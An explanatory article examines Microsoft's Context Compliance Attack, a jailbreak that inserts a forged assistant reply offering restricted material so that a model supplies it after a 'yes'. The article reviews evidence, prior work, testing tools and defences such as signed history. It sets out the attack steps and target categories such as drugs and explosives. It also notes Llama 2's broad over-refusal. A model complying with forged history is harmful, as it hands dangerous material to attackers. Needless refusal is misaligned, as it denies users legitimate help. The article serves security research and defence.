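# Microsoft's Context Compliance Attack: "Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think"

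## What is the Context Compliance Attack, and why does it work?

The Context Compliance Attack (CCA) is a method for getting a chat model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker sends the model a conversation history containing an assistant reply that the model never wrote. In that reply, the assistant offers the restricted material. The attacker then answers "yes", and the model often supplies it.

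Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using very large collections of writing, and then train it to behave as an assistant. This second stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is any input that gets a model to produce output its safety training should have prevented.

The name Context Compliance Attack (CCA) comes from Russinovich and Salem (2025), *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, a preprint dated 7 March 2025. Mark Russinovich is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Ahmed Salem also works at Microsoft. Russinovich alone signed a companion post with the same title, published on the Microsoft Security Response Center blog on 13 March. An abridged Japanese version, *あなたが思うより、ジェイルブレイクは簡単*, followed on 17 March. Both the preprint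 and the post report that the attack worked on nearly every model tested, with Meta's Llama 2 as the exception. Microsoft also added an automated version of the attack to PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for testing generative AI systems for security and safety failures.

### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". To hold a conversation, the program that calls the model (the client) therefore sends everything said so far with each request, as a list of messages. Each message, or turn, has content and a label for the role that supposedly wrote it, usually "user" or "assistant".

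Suppose someone asks how long to bake a sponge cake, and the model answers 25 minutes at 180 °C. The person then asks whether the same time holds for cupcakes. This last question makes sense only with the earlier turns, so the client sends all three, with the two questions labelled user and the answer labelled assistant. The provider's software joins them into one text, with markers showing where each turn starts and what its role is. The model then continues the text from the start of the next assistant turn.

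The list doesn't show who wrote the assistant turn. The client could have altered that turn before sending it back, so that it gives the baking time and then asks whether the user would like a recipe for lemon icing. If the last user turn then reads "yes, please", the model will very probably write out the recipe, because the text it has to continue contains the offer, even though the model never made it.

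Providers allow this openly. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and shows a request in which the developer has written one by hand. This arrangement scales easily because the provider doesn't have to store conversations, and it lets developers freely control what the model sees. Microsoft names ChatGPT and its own Copilot as systems that instead keep the conversation on their servers, where an ordinary user cannot insert an assistant reply.

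### The four steps, and how they differ from other jailbreaks

CCA is the icing example with a restricted subject in place of the icing. Russinovich and Salem set it out in four steps:

1. The attacker opens a conversation on a sensitive topic.
2. The attacker adds a fabricated assistant reply. It discusses the topic briefly, signals a readiness to go further, and closes with a yes-or-no question that offers the restricted material.
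3. The attacker answers yes.
4. The model continues the conversation it has received and produces the material.

The final user message contains nothing objectionable. The wording that spells out the restricted material is in the turn labelled as the assistant's. The result looks like a conversation, but the attacker writes all the turns in advance and the model answers once.

Some other jailbreaks take more work because they use optimization to find adversarial text. An algorithm tries different strings of characters at the end of a harmful request and keeps the ones that raise the probability of a compliant answer. This takes a lot of computation and, in its standard form, access to the model's internals. CCA requires neither, which is why Russinovich and Salem call it "optimization-free".

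Another family of attacks builds up over many real turns. The best known is Crescendo, an earlier attack from the same two researchers, which gradually leads the model towards prohibited output (Russinovich and Salem, 2025). The model writes every reply itself, so the attacker has to get it to comply at each stage. CCA skips these stages by supplying a fabricated history in which the model has already complied. This only works on systems that accept conversation history from the client, whereas Crescendo needs only a chat window.

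A forged turn is also easy to confuse with a prefill, which is text that the caller supplies as the start of the model's next reply. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the developer follows a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" with the opening words of the answer, up to the bracket, and the model adds the letter C. A prefill fixes how the reply begins, whereas a forged turn is complete and followed by a user message, so the model writes its own reply from the first word and could open with a refusal. Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs call its models) rejects prefills for all models after the Claude 4.5 generation but still accepts handwritten assistant turns earlier in the list, so blocking prefills does not prevent CCA.

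### Why the model complies

Microsoft attributes the vulnerability to the system around the model. In its post, the company argues that many AI systems focus their safety work on the user's latest input and accept the conversation history with "minimal validation". Russinovich and Salem also treat reliance on client-supplied history as the underlying design flaw.

The missing check explains how a forged turn reaches the model, but not why the model then provides something it would have refused if asked directly. Instructions for a weapon are as dangerous after a "yes" as before it, so a model could refuse on that ground alone, regardless of who wrote the earlier turns. Llama 2 did so in Microsoft's tests when given the same kind of forged history. The rest of the explanation must therefore lie in what models learn. Russinovich and Salem describe the model as "convinced" by the manipulated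 dialogue, but they ran no experiment to find out why the dialogue has this effect.

The simplest candidate explanation is that language models fundamentally predict how a text continues, and in ordinary writing, an offer followed by an acceptance leads to the thing offered. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a concept of itself or to give its own words special weight.

Duan and Qian (2025), in *Trojan Horse Prompting*, describe much the same attack on an image-generating version of Google's Gemini and offer a more specific explanation, which they call asymmetric safety alignment. They argue that safety training contains many examples in which a user asks for something harmful and the right response is to refuse, while the assistant turns in the same data are approved, safe responses. A model therefore gets plenty of practice in refusing harmful content labelled as the user's,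 but almost none in disowning harmful content labelled as its own. "Trust" here means only that training never gave the model a reason to treat an assistant turn as suspect.

The idea is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Duan and Qian examined no training data. In their abstract, they claim a significantly higher success rate than attacks placed in the user's message, but their results section consists of sample images and gives no success rates. The discussion and conclusion section contains the words "Work in progress".

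### Evidence on how models tell roles apart

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides firmer evidence by examining how models internally represent who wrote a piece of text. It starts from the flattened text described above, where the label on an assistant turn amounts to the message "this is my own output, trust and continue". The paper asks whether the label or something else leads a model to treat text as its own.

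To find out, they wrapped neutral passages of web text in each of five role labels. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only how the label affected the activations. They next ran the probe on a real conversation about growing tomatoes, and it identified the roles correctly even after they removed every label. When they wrapped the entire conversation in a user label, the text in the assistant's style still scored 92% as assistant text and 1% as user text. Style also outweighed the label in larger samples. Across four models, assistant-style text labeled as the output of an external tool still scored between 85% and 98% as assistant text.

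This confusion affects how models behave. In one experiment, the team added forged reasoning to the user's message, written to resemble the private notes that recent models produce before they answer. Six OpenAI models that refused almost every harmful request without the forgery complied with about 60% of them on average when it was added. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. But when the team reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the models had weighed the argument on its merits, its quality would have mattered more than its style.

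A forged turn in CCA has an advantage over all of these forgeries because it carries the genuine assistant label and can easily match the assistant's style too, so the two cues agree. Ye and colleagues list faked assistant history among the attacks that imitate a more trusted role, but they did not test it, and they leave open whether other families of attack work through the same confusion. Their probes covered only four models, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and of moderate size. Role confusion is therefore a well-supported explanation of some related attacks and a likely explanation of part of CCA. It also suggests that Microsoft's diagnosis is too narrow, because a provider could verify every assistant turn and still receive user messages with pasted text in the assistant's style.

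Models do, however, carry information about which text is theirs. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-word predictions, which is low when a model is confident and high when it spreads probability across many words. Five chat models read their own and each other's replies to the same 20 prompts, all presented as assistant turns. Every model was most confident on its own text. The effect was essentially absent in models of about two billion parameters and clearest in those of about 70 billion, and a version of Llama without the later training stage did not show it. When asked, models could also report that part of a reply had come from elsewhere, but this explicit recognition used a separate mechanism that became active only just before the model had to give its verdict. A model may therefore be able to tell its own text from a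 forgery and still answer a forged history without using that ability.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the situation that CCA creates. They use "prefill" for any inserted assistant text, but they measured complete fabricated turns separately. They chose trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, so that refusing harmful content could not be mistaken for recognizing a forgery. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way seven times out of seven, inserted an earlier turn in which it had supposedly chosen the other option, and asked for a final answer. They then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

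Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its preference, depending on the kind of insertion, and raised no false alarms. Fabricated past turns were the hardest for it to detect. Several other models hardly ever noticed any insertions. An attacker using CCA does not ask the model whether the history is genuine. In a separate test on ordinary multi-turn conversations, 14 models almost never remarked on a replaced assistant turn when simply told to continue, and only Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

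Wang and colleagues also found that a model can depart from a forged turn without recognizing the forgery. In 28% of trials with fabricated past turns, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but, when asked, accepted the forged text as its own. The figure is weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would fail, because their follow-up question invited the model to reconsider and CCA's "yes" does not. It does show that resisting a forgery and detecting one are separate abilities, and that a model firmly enough disposed to refuse could withstand CCA without noticing the tampering.

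## How strong is Microsoft's evidence?

Microsoft tested the attack on about twenty models, with about ten prohibited tasks for each. The researchers tried each task up to five times, counted it as a success if any attempt produced the prohibited material, and checked the outputs by hand. The results are good evidence that the attack can work on a wide range of models, but much weaker evidence of how often it works or which models resist it best.

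### The tests and their results

Microsoft's blog post reports results for 20 models on ten tasks, which cover self-harm, illegal drugs, a toxin, hate speech, fraud, malware, violence, profanity, explosives and sexual content. The attack succeeded in 162 of the 200 pairs of model and task (81%). One of those successes, for Phi-4 on the violence task, is in brackets, which the post does not explain. In the table below, the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

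| Tasks on which the attack succeeded | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and 34B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2 Flash |
| 9 of 10 | Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, QwQ 32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| 8 of 10 | o3-mini |
| 7 of 10 | Phi-4, o1 |
| 6 of 10 | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B |
| 0 of 10 | Llama 2 7B and 70B |

Developers released these models between 2023 and early 2025, so the table covers models several generations older than those in use at the end of 2026.

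Sexual content was the hardest category for the attack. It accounts for 7 of the 18 failures outside Llama 2, and according to Microsoft's preprint it took up to five attempts on some models.

The preprint covers 18 models and 11 tasks. The post adds QwQ 32B and Gemma 3 27B and leaves out a task about sexual violence, although its text still refers to 11 tasks. The figure of 162 out of 200 therefore applies only to the post.

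Checking outputs by hand is one of the stronger parts of the design. Many jailbreak studies use another language model as the judge, and judges make different mistakes on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft's research division, gives an example of two systems that can each be jailbroken half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of the outputs from each can report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it wrongly flags more safe answers on the first and misses more harmful ones on the second. Human checkers can avoid much of this error, but they also need a clear standard, and Microsoft doesn't state what counted as completing a task or how many people checked each output.

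### What "any of five attempts" measures

The term "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, most published rates instead give the share of goals that an attacker reached, however many attempts that took. The difference can be large. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

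1 − (1 − p)^K.

A model with a 20% chance of complying on each attempt has a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, chance of complying at least once in five attempts. A 5% chance per attempt becomes 23%, and a 50% chance becomes 97%. A success in Microsoft's table could therefore mean that a model complied every time or only once in five. A failure is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model with a 20% chance of complying would refuse all five times about a third of the time.

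Excluding Llama 2, the attack succeeded in 90% of the pairs. A success rate of only 37% per attempt, if it were the same for every pair, would produce that result. The true rate is probably higher, because Microsoft's preprint reports that most tasks succeeded on the first trial. But it gives no counts, and a first-attempt success rate for each model would have resolved this uncertainty.

Whether this is a serious flaw depends on the claim. Someone who wants prohibited material can try again, and each attempt at CCA takes one request. If the claim is that a persistent attacker can usually get the material, counting a success in any of five attempts is reasonable. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of adversarial testing, which they call an "existence proof", and exempt it from most of their criticism. Microsoft's main claim, that nearly all the tested models are vulnerable, is of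 this kind.

The table is a poor basis for ranking models, though. The attack succeeded on nine tasks against GPT-4o and seven against o1, so one success on each of two more tasks would bring o1 level. It would also be unfair to compare the 81% with the rate for another jailbreak that allowed one attempt, or fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

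Sampling settings can also change the measured success rate. Chat models choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness had raised some requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, which over many attempts makes at least one success likely.

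Five attempts would magnify this effect much less than 49 would, but Microsoft doesn't report the temperature. It also doesn't say whether each attempt used a newly written assistant reply or the same one, or whether the providers' content filters were on. The filters matter because Microsoft recommends them as a protection against this attack. The same researchers were more careful about filters a year earlier. When they tested Crescendo, the attack that builds up over real turns, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), they marked the cases in which the model complied but a filter then acted on its output.

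### Would the models have complied anyway?

A jailbreak has succeeded only if the model would otherwise have withheld the material. Neither version of Microsoft's work reports asking for it directly, which is the obvious way to check.

This is a real concern because researchers often label harmless requests as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one large comparison of jailbreaks whose 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same prompts 50 times each, at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had reached 88% on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

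Some of Microsoft's tasks are mild too. One asks for a profane rant about inflation, and another for a story with a fight in it. Many models might write these without any trick. The attack still succeeds in 127 of 160 pairs, or 79%, when these tasks are excluded. The remaining tasks include drug synthesis, explosives and malware, which a safety-trained model should refuse, but Microsoft offers no evidence that these models refused them when asked directly. Such evidence is not hard to collect. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), which tests Crescendo on ten tasks with 20 attempts per model and task, includes an appendix showing that the models refuse the direct requests.

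For CCA, the nearest substitute is *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University who wanted a safety benchmark that others could easily update. They used four multi-turn attacks, including CCA, to turn 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, into a large pool of prompts. They then selected 500 prompts, favouring those that worked on several of four small models, and tried them on ten other models, six of which also appear in Microsoft's table.

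On average, 78.1% of the selected prompts succeeded, compared with 18.4% of the original HarmBench requests with no attack added. The 78.1% combines four attacks, and the paper gives no separate rate for CCA. Selection also raised the rate considerably, since 500 prompts drawn at random from the same pool succeeded 46.0% of the time. An attacker might reach 78.1% by first trying out prompts on other models, but 46.0% is closer to what the four attacks achieve without that preparation.

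The 18.4% is a rough estimate of the baseline that Microsoft left out. If someone made each plain request five times, and a model always answered some requests and always refused the rest, the rate would stay at 18%. If every request had the same 18.4% chance each time, the rate would climb to 64%, the most that five independent attempts could produce from that average. Microsoft's 81% is above this whole range. The tasks differ and only some of the models are the same, so this is not a proper control, but it suggests that the forged history was responsible for much of the success. Evidence from outside Microsoft also supports this. *Response Attack* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average success rates of 89% and 95% for two versions of a related forged-reply technique on eight models, counting success in any of up to three tries.

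A lack of comparison also weakens one of Microsoft's secondary claims. According to the post, a model that has given way on one topic "often becomes more willing" to discuss related ones, though the preprint says only that it "may become" more likely to do so. The idea is plausible, and Crescendo relies on something similar. Its designers think that a model that has written enough related content will eventually override its safety training. But Microsoft gives no figures for the effect in CCA. To measure it, the researchers would have to make the same second request with and without an earlier success.

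### What Llama 2's resistance shows

The attack failed in all 50 attempts against each of the two Llama 2 models, with five attempts at each of the ten tasks in the post. Luck is a poor explanation for this. If the chance of success were the same for every task and above about 6% per attempt, the probability of 50 straight failures against a model would be less than one in twenty.

The Llama results do not fit well with Microsoft's view that the vulnerability is architectural. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are both open-weight models from Meta, so whoever runs them can write any conversation history they like. Yet the attack succeeded on all ten tasks with Llama 3.1 and on none with Llama 2. The difference must come from the models themselves. Safety training is the most likely cause, but the two generations also differ in other ways, and Microsoft did not investigate the cause.

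Llama 2 is notorious for refusing too much, which may explain its resistance to CCA, so we can't conclude that Meta once solved the problem and then lost the solution. Zhang and colleagues call the 7B version "a very conservative model" and suggest this as the reason for its relatively low success rate on their single-turn benchmark. Microsoft's results fit that description, because Llama 2 also refused the profane rant and the fight scene. A model that avoids anything sensitive will resist a forged offer of dangerous material, but it will also refuse many legitimate requests. Microsoft could have tested for this by forging an offer of something harmless that sounds sensitive, such as advice on storing household bleach safely, and checking whether Llama 2 still refused, but it reports no such test. Llama 2 therefore shows that training can make a model resist CCA, but not that it can do so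 without making the model refuse too many legitimate requests.

The resistance doesn't extend to every attack either. When Russinovich and colleagues tried Crescendo by hand on Llama 2 70B, with no more than four attempts per task, it succeeded on all ten tasks, several of them in the same categories as the CCA tests. This is possibly because Crescendo's messages are innocuous and make little or no direct reference to the target, whereas the forged turn in CCA explicitly offers the dangerous material. A model that is sensitive to explicit mentions of such material would then resist CCA but not Crescendo. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama 2, but it would account for both results without assuming that the model can recognize a forged history.

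## Was the attack new, and how was the post received?

Russinovich and Salem call CCA a "novel" method. Their specific method was new, but other researchers had written about the underlying idea, forged conversation history, in 2024. The visible response to the post was more adoption than debate, as security news sites repeated it and developers of testing tools built the attack into their software.

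### Earlier and simultaneous work

Wei, Zhao and colleagues had already pointed out in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) that anyone who uses a chat model through an API supplies the conversation history and can therefore supply a malicious one. They posted the paper in May 2024 and revised it that September, about six months before Microsoft's preprint. Their main finding is that fabricated history, including invented replies in which the assistant accepts a request, can make models much more likely to produce disallowed material.

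That covers the central element of CCA. Wei and colleagues started from the assumption that an attacker using an API can write the history, which Microsoft presented in 2025 as a basic design flaw. They therefore spent little time on that case and concentrated on the harder one of a chat website, where the user can only type messages. They found that forged history could work there too.

Llama 2 resisted CCA, the simple form of forged history that Microsoft tried, but Wei and colleagues report a success rate of up to 97% on it with a more elaborate attack. The model therefore wasn't immune to forged history in general.

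Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) posted a paper on a related attack, *Dialogue Injection Attack*, on 11 March, four days after the date on Microsoft's preprint. They too observe that API users can set the assistant's earlier replies, and they found that invented history makes jailbreaks more successful on recent models. Within ten queries, their attack succeeded on 89% of the requests in a public test set with Llama 3.1 8B and on 82% with GPT-4o. Microsoft's success rates on the same two models were similarly high, although the tasks, the number of tries and the attacks differ. Neither paper could have grown out of the other in four days, which makes their agreement more convincing.

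Meng and colleagues also call their approach "novel", and describe their research as the first step in exploring how dialogue history can strengthen jailbreaks. The 2024 paper undercuts that claim too. Researchers may overlook earlier work partly because the idea has no settled name, so a search for one term could easily miss papers that use another. Wei and colleagues call it chat history tampering, Meng and colleagues call it dialogue injection, Microsoft calls it context compliance, and Duan and Qian, also in 2025, call it Trojan Horse prompting.

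Microsoft's preprint doesn't cite the 2024 study on forged history, which Cheng'an Wei led. The "Wei" among its nine references is Alexander Wei, lead author of a 2023 paper on why safety training fails. A reader of the preprint would therefore not learn that the weakness was already documented, though the omission doesn't show that Russinovich and Salem knew of the earlier study and ignored it.

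The list does include a similar attack, many-shot jailbreaking. Its prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the real question. Microsoft groups it with jailbreaks that rely on carefully engineered prompts, and contrasts them with the simpler CCA. CCA does take less effort, since it needs one invented reply instead of many, but both attacks show the model an assistant that has already cooperated.

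### What Microsoft added

The post's clearest addition is an attack that requires only one invented reply and a "yes". This result is useful because it shows that an attacker who controls the conversation history often doesn't need the more complicated methods used in other attacks. The attack's simplicity also makes the weakness easy to explain to software developers who don't follow jailbreak research.

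Second, Microsoft added tests of closed models from Anthropic and Google. Wei and colleagues had tested ChatGPT and several open-weight models, including Llama, Gemma and Vicuna. After Microsoft's tests, a designer could no longer assume that the problem was confined to ChatGPT and open-weight models.

Microsoft also gave the attack a name and a working tool, which strongly influenced what happened next. It is therefore reasonable to call the four-step recipe novel, but the vulnerability was not new, and providers could have read about forged conversation history well before March 2025.

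### Press coverage and the incident database

Security news sites picked up the work quickly and added little to it. SecurityWeek's *New CCA Jailbreak Method Works Against Most AI Models* summarizes the preprint and the post, and quotes only the two researchers. It calls the method new and mentions no earlier work on forged history. It also reports that Microsoft ran five trials for each task, but leaves out that one success in five was enough to count, which readers need to know to interpret "works against most AI models".

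GBHackers' *New Context Compliance Exploit Jailbreaks Major AI Models* likewise retells the post and stresses how simple the method is. Cyber Security News went slightly beyond the evidence by saying that the model complies because it mistakes the inserted text for its own earlier statements. Microsoft suggested a similar explanation but never tested it.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, holds a full copy of Microsoft's post as report 4947. This entry is not evidence that anyone used CCA to cause harm. The database's editorial guide defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and a report as a source document that editors attach to an incident.

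The page for report 4947 shows no incident number, so it is unclear which incident, if any, the post belongs to. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the incidents that the database added in February and March 2025, and later continued the list for April and May. None of the titles from incident 914 to incident 1084 refers to CCA. The database does record jailbreaks that someone has allegedly misused, such as incident 1016, which concerns a jailbroken version of the app-building service Lovable and the phishing pages it reportedly produced. Microsoft's post describes a weakness and the company's own tests of it, which fits better with what the database calls an issue, an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

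### Adoption by testing tools

Microsoft's preprint already linked to an implementation in PyRIT. Version 0.7.0 of the toolkit added CCA and many-shot jailbreaking, according to *Recent Releases of pyrit*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes. The user states a goal, and a second language model writes the invented conversation. PyRIT then sends that conversation to the model under test and can score the answer.

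The attack has since changed its name in PyRIT. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers rewrote large parts of the toolkit for version 0.10.0 to structure its attacks better. The original component will be removed in version 0.12.0 and replaced by ContextComplianceAttack, according to its reference page, Microsoft's *pyrit.orchestrator.ContextComplianceOrchestrator*. The reorganization did not change how the attack works.

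CCA was still in the toolkit in June 2026, when Microsoft generated the examples for its *Single-Turn Attacks* page. The CCA example there ended in a refusal, but a single attempt against an unnamed model can't show whether newer models resist the attack. According to the same page, many of the attacks listed would not get their own component if someone added them today, because most amount to an ordinary request with some prepared text.

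Promptfoo, a tool from outside Microsoft that developers use to test applications built on language models, also includes the attack. Its *Context Compliance Attack Plugin* generates forged conversations on subjects such as drug synthesis, malware and financial fraud. The plugin's documentation uses Microsoft's name for the attack but doesn't credit the company. It classifies CCA under two headings from a widely used list of security risks in language-model applications, prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Prompt injection fits well, but the disclosure heading is a stretch, since instructions for making a drug are dangerous but aren't anyone's confidential data.

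The plugin also judges answers differently. Microsoft checked only whether the model produced the prohibited material. Promptfoo also counts it as a failure if the application treats the invented history as legitimate, and it lists pointing out that the conversation looks manipulated as one sign of a good response. Wang and colleagues found that a model can resist a forgery without recognizing it, so a model could refuse every time and still do badly on promptfoo's test. Promptfoo's failure rates are therefore not comparable with the figures in Microsoft's table, although both tests are called CCA.

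Zhang and colleagues used CCA in their Jailbreak Distillation benchmark. This is only a modest sign of acceptance among researchers, because some of that team also worked at Microsoft.

### Should Microsoft have released a tool with the post?

Microsoft said it published the attack to raise awareness and to encourage designers of AI systems to add safeguards. It released the PyRIT version so that researchers could reproduce the attack on their own systems. A developer who reads that "most" models are vulnerable still doesn't know whether a particular application is, but can easily find out by running this ready-made test.

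However, an attack that requires no skill spreads easily. Anyone who can call an API can carry out CCA, and a tool that writes the forged conversation makes this even easier.

PyRIT probably adds less to this risk than the description does. Someone who wants a single prohibited answer can write the invented reply by hand in a minute or two, whereas PyRIT requires installing a Python package and connecting it to a second model. Microsoft recommends using a second model without safety filtering, because a filtered one may refuse to help. A person who already has an unfiltered model has less need to jailbreak another one, unless the target is much more capable. PyRIT's main advantages are that it can run many goals at once, record the conversations and score the results. These matter most to someone testing a system, though they would also help an attacker who wanted prohibited material in bulk.

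The earlier research weakens the case for secrecy further. Wei and colleagues had published in 2024, and Meng and colleagues were about to publish, so Microsoft could not have kept the idea secret by staying silent, though fewer people might have heard of it. A post by the chief technology officer of Azure reaches many more people than an academic preprint, including both the designers Microsoft wanted to warn and people who would misuse the method.

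Whether that wider audience does more good than harm depends largely on how quickly developers respond. Meng and colleagues argue that developers can add known jailbreak prompts to a model's safety training, and they report that two published attacks had success rates 67% and 99% lower on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 2 7B. This is some evidence that publication helps defenders, although the two models differ in many other ways. Developers can't retrain the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so those copies stay as vulnerable as before while knowledge of the attack spreads.

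Microsoft's handling of its earlier jailbreaks suggests that the tool is not the most unusual feature of this release. In 2024 the company published Skeleton Key, an attack that persuades a model to loosen its own rules. *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* explains that Microsoft had found models from six other companies vulnerable and told the affected vendors before publication. Microsoft also updated its own products and added the attack to PyRIT. With Crescendo, it also shared its findings quickly with other AI vendors so that they could check whether they were affected.

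The post on CCA mentions no such advance notice. Microsoft may have given it privately, or may have seen little point, because CCA uses a feature that providers openly document and there was no hidden bug to fix before publication. Notice would still have given the companies whose models failed the test time to adjust their filters, or to begin training against forged offers, before the instructions were public.

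## Would Microsoft's proposed defences work, and have providers adopted them?

Microsoft proposes two defences for models that run behind an API. The provider can either keep the conversation on its own server or sign it to detect changes. Either defence would stop CCA on a service that enforced it for every request. Providers have since built versions of both, but as of the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still accept assistant turns that the caller wrote.

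### Keeping the conversation on the server

With server-side history, the user sends only the new message, and the provider adds it to its own record of the conversation. An attacker therefore can't insert the forged offer. The "yes" follows the model's actual reply, so if the model refused, there is no offer to accept. The server must also accept only user messages as new input, because otherwise an attacker could submit the forged offer as an assistant turn and the server would store it.

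Microsoft concedes in its preprint that keeping every chat for every user could be expensive. A 10,000-word conversation takes up only about 60 kilobytes, so a million would fit on a phone. But images and files need far more space, and the provider also has to protect the stored conversations and eventually delete them. Some business customers don't want the provider to keep anything.

Microsoft is right that ChatGPT and Copilot are "not susceptible" to CCA itself, but storing the conversation doesn't protect them from other forms of forged history. Models can treat text inside a user message as earlier conversation, and Wei and colleagues used this to make forged history work on a chat website in 2024. If a service lets users switch models mid-conversation, a stronger model can also receive a weaker one's replies as its own history, including answers the stronger model would have refused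 to give.

The protection also comes from the product rather than the model inside it. ChatGPT offered GPT-4o when Microsoft ran its tests, and GPT-4o was vulnerable once Microsoft could supply the conversation history.

### Signing the history

Microsoft considers signatures more scalable because the client still stores the conversation and the provider only has to keep a secret key. The provider uses the key to compute a short tag for each turn. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag, and changing a turn invalidates its tag. A keyed hash is enough because the provider both creates and checks the tags.

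The sponge cake conversation shows how this could work. The user asks how long to bake the cake, and the provider computes a tag, t1, for the question. The model answers "25 minutes at 180 °C", and the provider computes a second tag:

t2 = H(key, account, conversation, 2, assistant, "25 minutes at 180 °C", t1)

Here H is the hash function, 2 is the turn's position and "assistant" is its role. The provider sends both tags back with the answer and doesn't need to store them. When the user asks about cupcakes, the client returns the two earlier turns with their tags, and the provider recomputes the tags. If the client has added an offer of lemon icing to the answer, the recomputed tag doesn't match t2, and the provider rejects the request before the model sees it.

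The items in the formula prevent different kinds of tampering. The role stops a client from relabelling its own message as the assistant's. The position and the previous tag stop the client from rearranging turns or removing one from the middle. The account and conversation stop it from reusing a genuine reply from another account or conversation.

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined models' private reasoning, which providers encrypt and give to the client to store. The encryption protected the content of each block of reasoning but did not tie the block to its context, so it remained valid in other conversations and even in other users' accounts. They recommend binding each block to its user, its session and the block before it. Providers introduced countermeasures after the researchers reported the problem.

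Checking a complete chain of tags does not stop someone from resubmitting an exact copy of an old conversation. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) address this in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, a design for AI agents that adds a number that rises at every step and rejects any request with an outdated number. The provider then has to store the current number, which loses part of the advantage of storing nothing. Resubmitted conversations matter little for CCA, because an exact copy contains only replies that the model really gave.

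A more serious limit is that a signature shows where a reply came from but not whether it is safe. A Crescendo attack would pass every check because the model itself writes all the replies. If a user switched models mid-conversation, a weaker model's earlier answer would also pass, unless the signature also named the model and the provider refused to carry the answer over.

### Why developers need to change the history

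Strict signing would also break many ordinary applications. A developer building a recipe assistant may write a few sample exchanges to show the model how long its answers should be. No model produced those answers, so they have no tags. Developers also edit real conversations, for instance to remove a customer's address, and shorten long ones by replacing early turns with a summary. Some applications let the user go back to an earlier point and continue differently from there. Others move a conversation to a different provider, which can't check the first provider's tags.

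Panfilov and colleagues propose technical solutions to some of these conflicts. A branch would inherit the chain up to the point where it splits off and then continue separately. For shortened conversations, the provider would require only that the remaining blocks be in the right order, because requiring an unbroken sequence would mean recomputing every later hash whenever a block is removed. It would check those blocks against one small stored hash that summarizes the session. Providers would also accept both old and new formats during a transition period, and would re-sign a customer's archived transcripts after confirming who owns them.

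A provider could also tag a summary of earlier messages like any other reply, if it wrote the summary itself. Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*, describes a request that returns a summary for the client to send in place of the earlier messages.

Sample exchanges and conversations from other providers are harder to handle, because the provider's own model didn't write their assistant turns. If the provider accepts these turns without tags, an attacker can use the same exception. The provider could pass them to the model under a separate label for text supplied by the developer, but the model would need training to treat that label differently. Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh role labels suggests this would work imperfectly. A more practical compromise may be to accept untagged assistant turns only from developers the provider has vetted.

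### What providers have adopted

Providers now commonly store conversations. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and conversations created with its Conversations API have no such limit. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has the same 30-day default, according to an answer on the company's support site. Google's Interactions API, which it recommends for new projects, also stores history unless the developer turns this off. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. The cost of storing history on the server, which may once have been the main obstacle, evidently isn't prohibitive.

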